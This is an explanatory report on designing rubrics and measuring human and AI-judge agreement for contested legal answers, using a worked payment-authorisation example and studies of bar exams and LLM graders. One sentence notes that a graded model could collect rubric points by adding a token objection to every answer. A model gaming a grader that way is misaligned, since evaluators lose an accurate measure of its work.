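Under the conclusion rubric, Answer 4 gets three points, one more than an answer that couldn't rule out a refusal by legal. A confident answer for D that quoted both messages would also get three. The second criterion penalizes Answer 4 again for the same disagreement, even though its reading is defensible. The authoring tips in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) include a warning against penalizing one error several times.

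Under the reasoning rubric, Answer 4 gets all ten points, and so would an equally careful answer for A. Answer 1 drops to four because it assumes the manager gave an instruction and never treats "in principle" as a difficulty. Answer 2 loses two points because it presents the case for B and C without explaining why A is still the most likely.

Four points may seem harsh for an answer whose conclusion six experts in ten share. Answer 1 loses six points for what it leaves out, not for its conclusion, but that is a large penalty if the auditor wanted a short reply. The worry behind the *TutorCaseBench* rule also applies here, because a model could collect points by adding a token objection to every answer. Evaluators who don't need the other side of the case can drop the third and fourth criteria and still avoid grading the conclusion.

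### Alternative paths and follow-on errors

Criteria that leave the conclusion open are enough when readers disagree only about the result of a step, but not when one reading removes a step. Nagl gives the example of a case with two steps, worth four and six points, in which the second arises only if the answer to the first is yes. A candidate who answers no to the first, for good reasons, never reaches the second.

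If the total stays at ten, this candidate can get at most 4/10, or 40 percent, for a flawless solution. If the grader rescales the total to four, the same candidate gets 4/4, or 100 percent, for a much shorter solution. A second candidate who earns all four points on the first step, answers yes, and earns five of the six points on the second step gets 90 percent, and so finishes behind the first candidate, who stopped early. Rescaling would also encourage candidates to look for the first defensible place to stop.

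Reading C creates this problem in the reasoning rubric. If the manager only gave an opinion, legal had no condition to meet, so the second criterion doesn't apply and a flawless answer for C can earn only seven points. Nagl's solution is to give a decision that adds or removes steps its own path, weighted so that equal performance earns equal points whatever the length. On the path for C, the remaining three points could go to explaining why legal's clearance didn't authorise the payment by itself. Someone still has to judge whether explaining this is as hard as interpreting "in principle", and Nagl leaves the rule for the total to the examiner.

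The question can also ask for the step that one reading skips. A German exam task may ask for an auxiliary opinion, in which candidates continue as if they had decided an earlier point the other way. The auditor could ask whether legal's reply would have met the condition if the manager had set one. Every answer then covers both steps and the total can stay at ten, though the answers get longer.

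A candidate who wrongly rejects the first step, by contrast, may then make a *follow-on error*, which is reasoning that is wrong only because of the earlier decision. Nagl cites a 2018 ruling by an administrative court in Braunschweig that examiners who penalise such an error again are counting one mistake twice. A court in Lüneburg held in 2024 that the examiner must judge how much a follow-on error should still count.

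Suppose the auditor's file shows that legal replied before the payment, but an answer dates the reply a day later and concludes that the condition was unmet when the money left. The grader deducts points once, for the wrong date. The conclusion follows from that date, so the grader judges it on the answer's own premise and does not deduct points for it. If the same answer also claims that the manager never mentioned legal, that is a new error, and the grader deducts points for it separately.

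A grader applying these rules has to record why a step is missing. An answer that leaves out legal's reply should lose points if the omission is an oversight, but not if the answer's reading makes the reply irrelevant. Some answers also contradict themselves, treating the manager's message as an instruction in one paragraph and an opinion in the next. Nagl says the judge must not simply pick the path that scores better in that case.

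### Yes-or-no items, levels and weights

In the studies Nagl reviews, graders agree more often on yes-or-no criteria than on finer scales. Part of this gain isn't real, because a coarser label hides differences between answers as well as between graders. Nagl suggests one step for each thing the answer has to do, with a few yes-or-no requirements in each step. The three points for legal's reply could become one for quoting "in principle", one for saying what the words held back or why they held back nothing, and one for connecting this with the manager's condition. The grading sheet should also separate "not met" from "not applicable" and "uncertain", so that an answer for C doesn't look incomplete.

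A rubric can list separate elements without requiring the judge to score each one separately. On four US law exams, Cope and colleagues found that the judge agreed best with professors when it used the most detailed rubric, but asking it for a separate score on each element did not improve agreement. Nagl treats this as a hypothesis because it comes from only four exams.

Small items can still be hard to judge. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two AI judges apply 931 yes-or-no criteria, written by experts for 65 questions about AI research, to the output of three AI research systems. The judges disagreed on 21.5 percent of the 2,793 pairs of verdicts. The rate was 27.9 percent for criteria that called for critical analysis and 14 to 15 percent for criteria about enumeration or depth. The rates by type are approximate, because the researchers sorted the criteria by keyword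 and one criterion could fall into several groups. None of the rates show which judge was right. Still, evaluators should expect more disputes about whether an answer "connects this with the manager's condition", which calls for analysis, than about whether it quotes "in principle".

Yes-or-no items can also fail when they describe levels of the same thing. In a set of graded chemistry answers that Rao and Callison-Burch used, one criterion credited a full explanation and another credited a partial one. On the partial criterion, the judge agreed with the human grader on only 15.6 percent of 32 answers, and it tended to give credit that the human had withheld. This is probably because the judge saw each criterion separately, and an answer that explains something fully also explains it partially. A single criterion with three levels would avoid this problem.

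However, graders can also disagree about which level to assign. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, the judge matched the reference label exactly 38 to 58 percent of the time on the four graded criteria, and came within one level 85 to 93 percent of the time. On factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion, it matched 87 percent of the time. That may be because facts are easier to judge than helpfulness or naturalness on any scale.

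The weights determine how much a disagreement costs. Let W be the total weight of the rubric and w_A the weight of the criteria that only an answer for A can meet. The best possible answer for B then scores

1 − w_A / W

In the conclusion rubric, w_A is 7 and W is 10, so even a perfect case for B scores only 0.3. An evaluator can calculate this maximum score for every reading in the reference set before grading starts.

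In the research benchmark, experts gave a weight of 1 to nice-to-have details and a weight of 3 to core findings, which made up 14 percent of the criteria. For the payment question, the evaluator could give the highest weight to explaining what "in principle" does in legal's reply, which a good answer for either A or B can do. The evaluator should have a program add up the points because, as Nagl notes, models make mistakes when they do it.

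### Overall marks and errors that fail an answer

German point schemes differ in how much room they leave for an overall impression. Some tie every point to a step. Others reserve a share for structure, style and language, which one proposal sets at 15 to 25 percent. A third type gives the grader a pool of points to award freely. Nagl rejects this pool because nobody can check it and it brings back the differences between graders that a scheme should remove. A small overall component is easier to defend. The grader might award up to a tenth of the points for a good sense of which issues matter or for a sound solution that nobody foresaw, and would have to give a written reason. On a ten-point scale, one extra point does little for an unforeseen reading that earns only three for the steps, so such an answer should also go back to the panel.

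Some errors should outweigh everything else in an answer. Under the reasoning rubric, a fluent argument for D would get seven points, three more than Answer 1. It would get 2 points for considering whether the manager gave an instruction, 0 for claiming that legal refused, 2 for acknowledging the words "no objection" in the reply, 2 for explaining them away as politeness, and 1 for concluding consistently that the manager authorised nothing.

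One repair is a criterion with negative weight. In Rao and Callison-Burch's scoring rule, penalties reduce the points earned, and the result can't fall below zero:

score = max(0, (points earned − penalties) / total positive weight)

A penalty of 4 for claiming a refusal leaves the answer for D with (7 − 4)/10, or 0.3, which is close to Answer 1's 0.4. A heavier penalty would lower the score further, but it guarantees a zero only if it is as large as all the points the answer can earn elsewhere. The other fix is a rule that certain errors, which examiners call *cardinal errors*, fail the answer whatever its total.

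Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested an AI judge on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates must write a judgment on a set of facts, and to pass they need 50 of 100 points and no cardinal errors. Three AI models wrote judgments, and the official committee graded them by its usual standards. GPT-4o then graded the same judgments, using eight criteria from the committee's own documents and a list of the correct findings. The committee gave 37, 30 and 8 points and found errors in all three that would have disqualified a candidate. GPT-4o gave 88, 90 and 85.

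The widest gap was in the use of legal provisions, worth 30 points. The committee found misapplied provisions and citations of articles that do not exist, and gave all three judgments zero, while the AI judge gave each 28. Their scores for language were much closer. The committee knew AI had written the judgments, which may have made it stricter, though its members said the work was too poor for that to matter. The study covered only three judgments and one AI judge, now an old model, so it can't show how common such gaps are. It also didn't test whether an explicit rule on cardinal errors would have helped, as Nagl points out. Such a rule could not have closed the whole gap, because the committee's totals were below 50 even without it.

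This result limits what an evaluator can conclude from Lin's. Lin's judges agreed with one another once they had the official answer, but the Polish judge had the correct analysis and still gave each judgment over 50 points more than the examiners did. The committee cared less about the decision than about whether the writer had applied the law correctly. One judgment reached a largely correct decision through bad reasoning, which a list of correct findings does little to help a grader catch.

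For the payment question, the list of failing errors should be short and factual. It might contain only two errors, claiming that legal refused and using invented quotations. If an evaluator added "fails to see that legal consented", every answer for B would fail, although the panel had admitted B. Examiners disagree about which errors should be enough on their own to fail a script, so the literature that Nagl reviews recommends setting the list in advance.

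The judge should report only whether a listed error occurs, and a program should apply the consequence. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that judges sometimes notice that an answer fails a requirement and then disregard the failure. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer didn't provide it but still preferred that answer for its better explanation.

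### Who drafts the rubric

Nagl reports that each question and its rubric took about three hours of expert time for one Chinese legal benchmark. Evaluators can have a model write the rubric instead, and Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with a human preference for each, and selected hard cases, including many in which the worse answer looked better because it was longer or more polished. Human annotators wrote rubrics of two to ten yes-or-no items from the instruction, without seeing the answers. Seven models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human-written one.

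The models picked the preferred answer in 47 to 60 percent of pairs with their own rubrics and in 73 to 85 percent with the human rubrics. Every model gained between 22 and 28 percentage points, and in tests with two of them, generating up to 32 rubrics per question did not close the gap. Zhang and colleagues also found that five methods for generating rubrics recovered between 26 and 54 percent of the human criteria, and that more than half of the criteria they produced matched no human one.

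One of the failures, which Zhang and colleagues call false precision bias, could easily happen on a contested question. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing rate. The generated rubric only checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3 percent passes and an answer that asks for the rate fails. A model that drafts a rubric for the payment question might likewise demand a definite yes or no.

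The human rubrics in this comparison are not a good template for contested questions either. Two annotators worked independently on each instruction, and a senior reviewer kept only criteria with consensus and removed any that seemed subjective or ambiguous. A reviewer who followed that rule might well delete the criterion about "in principle". The comparison also treats the human list as complete, so if the model writes a useful criterion that the annotators overlooked, it counts against the model.

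Lin gave a strong model the easier job of extracting questions and scoring standards from published exam documents, so it didn't have to decide for itself what a good answer would contain. A model could do similar work for the payment question by turning a finished reference set into criteria. Nagl asks that such a draft show where each criterion comes from: the task, the solution, the examiner's notes, or an addition by the model, such as a new alternative or a proposed weight. The examiner reviews and adopts the draft before grading begins. If someone later finds a defect, the examiner corrects it in a new version and regrades every earlier script on the criteria that changed. Otherwise, answers for C submitted before the panel added a path for C would stay at seven points.

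Before adopting a draft rubric, the evaluator can use it to grade one carefully argued answer for each reading. The answers for A, B and C should be able to reach full marks, and the answer for D should fail. An expert can run this check by hand in about an hour. The check doesn't show whether an AI judge would apply the rubric correctly, and Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that had been tested on alternative paths or follow-on errors.

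## Collecting human ratings and measuring disagreement

Comparing an AI judge's grades with human grades means little unless the evaluator also knows how much the human graders agree with one another. Even experts agree only moderately on long written answers.

### How far apart experts are

Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, studied a one-hour contracts question that 16 US law schools used in their final exams. The professor at each school sent in five answers, and the professors then graded all 80 on a five-point scale. Nagl reports that 17 professors graded without a scoring guide, and that a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58. This figure is an intraclass correlation (ICC), so 58 percent of the variance in grades came from real differences between the answers. The other 42 percent came from the graders, some of whom were harsher than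 others or saw merits in an answer that their colleagues didn't.

The mean of all 17 grades had a reliability of 0.96. A standard formula connects the two figures. If one grader has reliability r, the mean of k graders has

reliability of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one professor's ratings have a reliability of r = 0.58, the average rating has a reliability of 0.73 with two professors, 0.91 with seven and 0.96 with 17. Agreement with one professor is therefore a different standard for a judge than agreement with a panel, and the phrase "agreement with experts" doesn't show which was used.

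German figures are similar. In one study that Nagl cites, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts from a beginners' mock exam, with a model solution but no point scheme. On a scale that runs to 18 points, the grades from the most generous and the harshest grader of each script differed by 6.47 points on average. If the grades for a script roughly follow a bell curve, two graders picked at random would differ by about two points, which is still enough to fail a student whom someone else would have passed. In BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions, three reviewers graded 45 answers without seeing each other's grades, and the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.63.

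### Scores or comparisons

An evaluator can ask an expert to score each answer, pick the better of two, or mark every verdict that seems reasonable. Scores and comparisons are the most common. Psychologists have argued since the 1920s that people are better at comparing two things than at scoring one on its own.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on legal work in *JUDGMENTBENCH*. They took 30 tasks from a private benchmark owned by Harvey, a legal AI company, such as revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour and answering the arguments in a summary judgment brief. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers to each task, varying six qualities together: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take positions, and handling of ambiguity. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience,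 then judged the answers. On any one task, a lawyer either scored three answers against an expert-written rubric or compared three answers in pairs, never both.

When the researchers pooled the judgements for each task, the comparisons put the three levels almost exactly in the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908. The rubric scores barely recovered that order, with an average correlation of 0.150. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubric scoring.

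The gap is much smaller for a single judgement. Lawyers who compared two answers chose the higher-level answer 66.9 percent of the time. Rubric scores ranked the higher-level answer first 54.2 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Each pair of levels received about 17 comparisons per task. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9 percent chance of being right, a majority of 17 will be right about 93 percent of the time, so pooling produces a nearly perfect order even though each lawyer's advantage is modest.

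Many of the rubrics' criteria didn't distinguish between levels. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from two levels on one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. They acknowledge that this may be a problem with these rubrics and not with rubrics in general.

The quality levels are also artificial. Nagl objects that the instructions raised or lowered every quality together, while real answers differ in which issues they cover, and a rubric is meant to capture those differences. This is especially a problem for contested questions, because the "excellent" instructions asked for both more willingness to take positions and better handling of competing interpretations. On the payment question, an answer can do one without the other. Answer 1 commits to reading A, and Answer 2 explains why someone might hold B or C. The lawyers' preferences can't show which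 of the two they would have rewarded.

Length complicates the result further, since the better answers were usually longer. The researchers rewrote the weaker answer in 300 comparisons to reverse which one was longer, then asked some of the lawyers back to judge them. Assuming that extra length helps the better answer as much as shortness hurts it, they estimate that about 66 percent of the comparisons' 16.9-percentage-point advantage over chance was associated with length. If the same share applies throughout, about 5.7 points remain, for a win rate near 56 percent, barely above the rubrics' 54 percent. This calculation is rough. The rubric scores may also partly reflect length, and a legal answer may be longer because it covers more of the problem.

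In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) had an AI model grade 205 student scripts from four US law exams and checked its grades against the professors'. Nagl gives correlations of 0.78 to 0.93 when the model had a version of the professor's rubric, and 0.66 to 0.80 when it had only a general prompt. With the rubric, comparing the scripts in pairs did no better than scoring them.

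The difference between human and AI graders doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Yang and colleagues also tried eight AI graders, and all eight did better with comparisons. More likely, the results conflict because the two studies had different standards of success. Cope and colleagues used the professor's own grade, which presumably followed the same rubric they gave the model, so their test favoured rubric scoring. Yang and colleagues used the level named in the instructions to Claude, which the rubric writers had never seen. The law exams are closer to ordinary grading because students wrote the scripts and their strengths varied naturally. But a professor regraded only one question, so the study provides little evidence of how far two professors would have agreed.

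Neither study examined how comparisons affect a defensible minority reading. Suppose a rater who favours A sees a careful argument for A next to Answer 4, the careful argument for B. The rater may well choose the argument for A, and the record will look the same as if the rater thought B indefensible. Repeated over many raters, this ranks every good answer for B below every good answer for A. Evaluators could avoid this by comparing only answers that argue for the same reading, though nobody seems to have tested this approach. The raters' own reading then can't decide the choice, and evaluators can still use quick comparisons to judge how well each answer argues, the question comparisons suit best.

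### Letting raters accept more than one verdict

A *response set* is all the ratings a rater considers reasonable for an item. Most rating tasks make raters choose only one, so they don't collect response sets.

Suppose raters grade Answer 4 under forced choice, so each must pick "pass" or "fail". Half of them accept only "pass". The other half find the answer borderline and would accept either verdict. The recorded pass rate could be anywhere from 50 percent, if the borderline raters all pick "fail", to 100 percent, if they all pick "pass", even though the raters' opinions of the answer are the same in every case.

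Guerdan and colleagues express this as

O = Fθ

Here θ lists the share of raters who hold each response set, and O lists the share who pick each option when they have to choose. Each entry of the matrix F is the probability that a rater with a given response set picks a given option. With two options there are three possible response sets, and the equation becomes

O(pass) = θ(only pass) + f × θ(either)

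O(fail) = θ(only fail) + (1 − f) × θ(either)

where f is the probability that a borderline rater picks "pass". In the example, θ(only pass) and θ(either) are both 0.5, so O(pass) is 0.5 + 0.5f.

Working backwards from O to θ is difficult. Suppose 75 percent of raters picked "pass". This fits the example with f = 0.5, where everyone accepts "pass" and half also accept "fail". It fits equally well if nobody is borderline, three-quarters accept only "pass" and a quarter accept only "fail". If an AI judge fails Answer 4, half the raters would accept that verdict in the first case, but only a quarter would in the second. Collecting more forced choices wouldn't help the evaluator decide between the two cases, because both produce the same 75 percent.

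*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, covers nine commercial models as judges and eleven rating tasks on properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. People had rated the items by forced choice, so the researchers had to simulate what else each person would have accepted. They assumed that someone who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one with probability β. In the 75 percent example, with "pass" as the positive option, β is 1 if everyone who picked "fail" was borderline and 0 if nobody was. The researchers tried a range of values for β, taken from the AI judges, which could answer each item both by forced choice and by marking every acceptable option. The estimates of β differed a good deal between judges, running from 0.1 to 0.53 on one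 task about the fluency of summaries.

For each value of β, the researchers chose a judge by its agreement with the forced choices, then used it to decide which outputs to block and to estimate how common a property was. Judges chosen this way did up to 31 percent worse than judges chosen by agreement with response sets.

The 31 percent figure is a worst case from simulated response sets, not an estimate of what an evaluator usually loses. The best forced-choice measure compares the whole spread of human ratings with the spread of the judge's ratings, not just the majority labels. It did nearly as well as response sets when β was low, but fell behind once β reached about 0.2 or 0.3. The problem can appear even when human ratings aren't borderline. In one fluency test, the researchers set β to 0 for people, and a forced-choice measure still picked a judge whose estimate of the share of fluent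 texts was off by a further 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges themselves often accepted two options, which their forced-choice ratings didn't show.

The alternative measure is simple to calculate. For each option, the evaluator takes the share of raters who accept it and the share of the judge's repeated runs that accept it, and then adds up the squared differences:

error on an item = sum over options of (judge's share − raters' share)²

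In the borderline example, all raters accept "pass" and half accept "fail". A judge that always accepts only "pass" has an error of 0² + 0.5² = 0.25, while one that always accepts only "fail" has an error of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. Scoring by agreement with the majority label would also rank the first judge higher, but it would give the first judge the same score as one that always accepts "pass" and accepts "fail" half the time, whose error is 0.

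Evaluators who already have forced-choice ratings don't need to collect them all again. In the experiments, 100 ratings in both formats were enough to estimate F and choose almost equally good judges. For new tasks, Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding an option such as "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both verdicts seem reasonable. This captures the whole response set when there are two verdicts, but not for the payment question, where "maybe" wouldn't show whether a rater accepts A and B, A and C, or all three.

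A form for the payment question could ask each of the ten readers to mark every reading they would accept and star their favourite. The stars would still show six for A, three for B and one for C. The marks might show that nine accept A, seven accept B, four accept C and nobody accepts D. A grader who saw only the stars might treat B as a fringe view, although seven of the ten readers would accept it. The form would still need the stars, because each reader can mark several readings and the marks don't show how the readers' favourites are split.

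Marking every acceptable option probably takes more thought than picking one, and this format works only where the options are fixed, so it doesn't suit a score from 0 to 100. The model behind it also assumes that raters with the same response set lean the same way, which is doubtful here. An auditor who finds Answer 4 borderline may lean towards passing it because it takes the reservation seriously, while a clerk who sends payments may lean towards failing it for the same reason.

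### Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

The obvious figure to report, the percentage of items on which two raters agree, can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters, Ruth and Omar, each accept or reject 20 answers in an easy batch, where most answers are good, and 20 in a mixed batch.

| | Both accept | Only Ruth accepts | Only Omar accepts | Both reject | Agreement |
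|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy batch | 14 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| Mixed batch | 8 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 75% |

*Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of acceptance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. In the easy batch, Ruth accepts 17 of the 20 answers and Omar accepts 16. By chance they would both accept 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 of the answers and both reject 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, so the expected agreement, p_e, is 0.71. Their observed agreement is 0.75, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.14. In the mixed batch, Ruth accepts 11 answers and Omar accepts 10, which lowers p_e to 0.50. Their observed agreement is again 0.75, so kappa is 0.50.

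The low kappa does reflect real disagreement about which answers to reject. In the easy batch, at least one grader rejected six answers, but both rejected only one of them. In the mixed batch, both rejected seven out of twelve. But Ruth and Omar may have been equally careful both times, with few answers in the easy batch that deserved rejection. Comparing kappas from batches with different mixtures of answers is therefore risky. Kappa is also unstable in small batches. If Ruth had rejected one more of the answers that Omar rejected in the easy batch, kappa would have risen from 0.14 to about 0.38. Reporting the four counts lets a reader see all this.

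*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between two ratings of the same item. D_e is the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from all items. For accept-or-reject ratings the distance is 0 or 1, and alpha is 0.16 in the easy batch and 0.51 in the mixed one, close to kappa. Alpha also works with more than two raters, with missing ratings, and with other distances, which makes it useful for response sets. The distance between two sets could be 1 minus the fraction of their combined readings that appears in both. The sets {A, B} and {A} are then 0.5 apart, and {A} and {D} are 1 apart. Basic kappa would count both pairs as complete disagreement. The choice of distance determines how much each disagreement counts, so the evaluator should make it before looking at the ratings.

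The usual statistic for numerical scores is the ICC. The formula given earlier for AI judges also works for people if V_judges is replaced with V_graders, the variance that comes from some graders being harsher than others. Suppose Omar gives three scripts 6, 9 and 12 points and Ruth gives them 9, 12 and 15. The ordinary correlation between their grades is 1, but V_answers is 9, V_graders is 4.5 and V_rest is 0, so the ICC is 9 / 13.5, or 0.67. Nagl points out that an AI judge's grades can also have a correlation of 1 when every grade is three points too high, which doesn't change a ranking but can change who passes. Some published ICCs leave out V_graders and would be 1 for Omar and Ruth, so a report has to state which version it uses. BenGER's ICC of 0.63 includes V_graders.

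All three statistics are lower when raters disagree, but disagreement on an interpretive question may not be a flaw. The ten readers of the payment messages were qualified and careful, and they split six, three and one. Only 18 of the 45 possible pairs of readers favoured the same reading, which is 40 percent agreement. A training session that taught everyone to choose A might raise agreement to 90 percent, but it would make the data worse by hiding the split.

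### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Raters may disagree because they were careless or because their views really differ, and older research on essay grading often couldn't separate the two causes. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had many judges grade the same student papers and found that more than half the variability in grades came from random error or from the preferences of individual readers. An evaluator has to know the cause before asking for more care or adding raters, because those steps address random error and may not be needed when raters have different preferences.

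Suppose Ruth and Omar rate whether legal's reply supports the conclusion of Answer 4, that the payment was not authorised. Ruth says yes and Omar says no. There are at least four explanations, and each has its own remedy:

| Cause | What lies behind Omar's "no" | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rater error | He skipped the words "in principle" | Correct the rating and check his other work from that session |
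| Gap in the rubric | He took "supports" to mean "proves", and Ruth took it to mean "makes plausible" | Rewrite the criterion and regrade every answer on it |
| Rival readings | He hears "in principle" as a habit of speech | Keep both ratings and check his reading against the reference set |
| Different values | He sees the same doubt as Ruth but wouldn't call a payment unauthorised because of it | Ask whoever is responsible for the decision how much doubt is too much, or report the groups separately |

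The evaluator can look for errors and unclear criteria first, since these are easier to find and can look like deeper disagreements. The procedure below is a suggestion based on several lines of research, and nobody has validated it as a whole.

While still working, each rater notes the words in the answer or the evidence that decided the rating. Asking later may be less reliable, as *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) suggests. Its nine experts, who were language-technology researchers and IT professionals, had scored patent-based business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. They afterwards described their criteria in a questionnaire. Lin, Hirota and colleagues then edited a small language model to imitate each expert, first using only the expert's professional background and then adding the stated criteria. Adding the criteria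 made the imitation less accurate for seven experts, more accurate for one, and no different for one.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words, or that the questionnaire captured reasons they thought of only later. A more mundane explanation is that the 8-billion-parameter model was bad at using written criteria. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a rater's general account of their standards describes how they judged a particular answer.

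To look for errors, the evaluator gives raters some of the same items again weeks later, without telling them. If Omar now says yes and points to "in principle", he probably missed it before. But a changed rating isn't always a mistake. The full version of the model by Guerdan and colleagues is O = F(Eθ), where E describes how often raters overlook an option they would accept on a careful look, or accept one they shouldn't, and F describes which way raters lean on the day when they find an item borderline. Either can change a rating, but only E represents error. If Omar marks both "yes" and "no" as reasonable, the evaluator can infer from his changed rating that the item is borderline, but not how careful he was.

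If the ratings hold steady, the evaluator asks Ruth and Omar separately to explain the criterion in their own words. Different explanations point to a gap in the rubric. The evaluator then rewrites the criterion and tries it on new answers with new raters, because Ruth and Omar might agree the second time just to be polite. Clear rules can greatly improve agreement. On a Thai bar exam, alpha among three examiners was 0.36 overall but 0.75 where the grading rules were explicit. Nagl notes, however, that graders with the same rubric still vary in severity and in how they understand its criteria.

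A rewritten criterion can also produce agreement by allowing only one answer to the question. If the new wording is "legal's reply supports the conclusion only if it contains an explicit refusal", Ruth and Omar will agree at once, and every answer for B will lose the point. The evaluator can check for this by using the new wording to rate one good answer for each defensible reading. If the wording only clarifies what "supports" means, all of these answers should still be able to earn the point.

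When both raters understand the criterion the same way and still disagree, it helps to ask what evidence would change their minds. Suppose Omar says he would switch if old emails showed that this department uses "in principle" only when it has reservations. He and Ruth then disagree about what the messages mean, and if his reading is missing from the reference set, it goes to the panel. Suppose instead he says that no email would change his mind, because staff must be able to rely on a plain reply from the legal department. He and Ruth then disagree about who should bear the consequences of an unclear message. Reading more of the file can't settle that, and the evaluator shouldn't settle it by outvoting Omar.

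Rival readings won't always be this easy to distinguish from different values. On Dworkin's account of interpretation, values help determine which reading is best, so a rater may be unable to separate the two. The evaluator can record such a disagreement as both, since they keep the two ratings however it is classified.

Nobody can do all this for thousands of items. A reasonable sample would include the items raters disagreed on most and a few on which they all agreed, because raters can all make the same mistake.

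### Averaging ratings or keeping them apart

Averaging is useful because it makes grades more reliable. One law professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the mean of 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96, because averaging partly cancels out one grader's lapse or harsh mood. Averaging is also often necessary, since a student needs a grade and a training algorithm usually requires a single number.

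Human graders can share a bias, just as repeated runs of an AI judge can, and averaging won't remove it. Nagl cites studies in which law grades were higher for answers that were longer, used more legal jargon or had legible handwriting.

The 0.96 is also compatible with deep disagreement among the professors. It means only that another panel of 17 similar professors would produce nearly the same averages. Suppose 60 percent of qualified graders give an answer 10 points and 40 percent give it 0, because they hold different readings. Large panels will consistently average about 6, the same mark they would give an answer that everyone finds mediocre, even though no grader thinks this answer deserves a 6.

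Lin and colleagues argue for keeping such differences visible because they think disagreement between experts can reflect real diversity in professional judgement, and a single stable standard may not exist. They found that the unedited model's scores exactly matched one expert's on 34 percent of test items and another's on 2 percent, so the experts didn't all score alike. This doesn't show that each expert had good reasons for their scores. An evaluator who kept every rating as a legitimate perspective would keep the ratings Omar gave after skipping words as well as those he had considered.

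Evaluators should handle disagreement according to its cause rather than by a general policy. They can average out slips and differences in severity, but should keep rival readings and different values separate. For the payment question, they could group raters by the reading they favour and report each group's average score and size. Comparing the averages also helps show whether raters are grading the argument or its conclusion. If supporters of B give Answer 4 an average of nine out of ten and supporters of A give it eight, both groups are grading the argument. If supporters of A give it three, they are probably marking it down for its conclusion, and evaluators should go back to those raters before using their grades for anything else.

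Keeping the full distribution of ratings requires more raters than calculating a mean, because a small sample measures only roughly how opinion divides. If six out of ten readers favour A, the true share among all qualified readers could plausibly be between 31 and 83 percent. Narrowing that to within ten percentage points either way would take more than 90 readers, which is impractical for most projects. The 60, 30 and 10 percent in the payment example are therefore rough estimates, and a model that answered 50, 35 and 15 might be closer to the true shares.

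Three raters are too few to reliably show that a question is contested. If 60, 30 and 10 percent of potential raters favour three different readings, three independent raters will all favour the same one about 24 percent of the time. An affordable plan is to start with three ratings per item, then send every item that splits the raters to a larger panel, along with a random sample of the unanimous items. The evaluator should store each rating separately, with the rater's group and reasons, because averaging loses the split between raters, which some newer reward models can learn from.

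## Testing an AI judge on contested answers

An evaluator who stores each human rating separately can compare an AI judge with individual readers as well as with their average. Comparing it with individuals is more informative on contested answers, because a judge can stay close to the average and still never grade the way some qualified readers do.

### A gap in the Thai grading rules

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 AI judges grade the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. The answers were five candidates' responses to three questions from a mock exam taken by 42 people and eight AI models. One of the five candidates was Claude 4.6 Opus, which also served as a judge. The examiners didn't know that any candidate was a machine. Every grader worked from the same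 four documents: the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's answer. The examiners did not discuss grading standards beforehand, because the researchers wanted to see the differences that such a discussion would remove.

Under the regulation, a grader first decides whether the final answer matches the model answer and then how good the reasoning is:

| Reasoning | Points if the final answer matches | Points if it differs |
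|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | no level |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | no level |

In the one question that caused the trouble, a company had replaced its directors and registered the change. Before the official gazette published the change, two former directors bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The model answer is that the seller can demand the price from the company, because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects a seller who acted in good faith. Three of the five candidates reached the right conclusion but argued from the general rule in Section 1023 without citing Section 1023/1. At least one of them still gave much of the substance of the good-faith argument. The regulation doesn't specify how many marks to deduct for omitting the section.

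Examiner A treated the missing citation as decisive and gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points. Examiners B and C treated it as a gap in otherwise sound reasoning. B gave 7, 7 and 6 points, and C gave 8, 7 and 6.5. Graders could disagree in the same way over the payment rubric, which awards three points for arguing from the wording of legal's reply. If an answer says that legal "agreed only in general terms" but never quotes "in principle", one grader might award nothing and another all three points, and either score would be consistent with the rubric.

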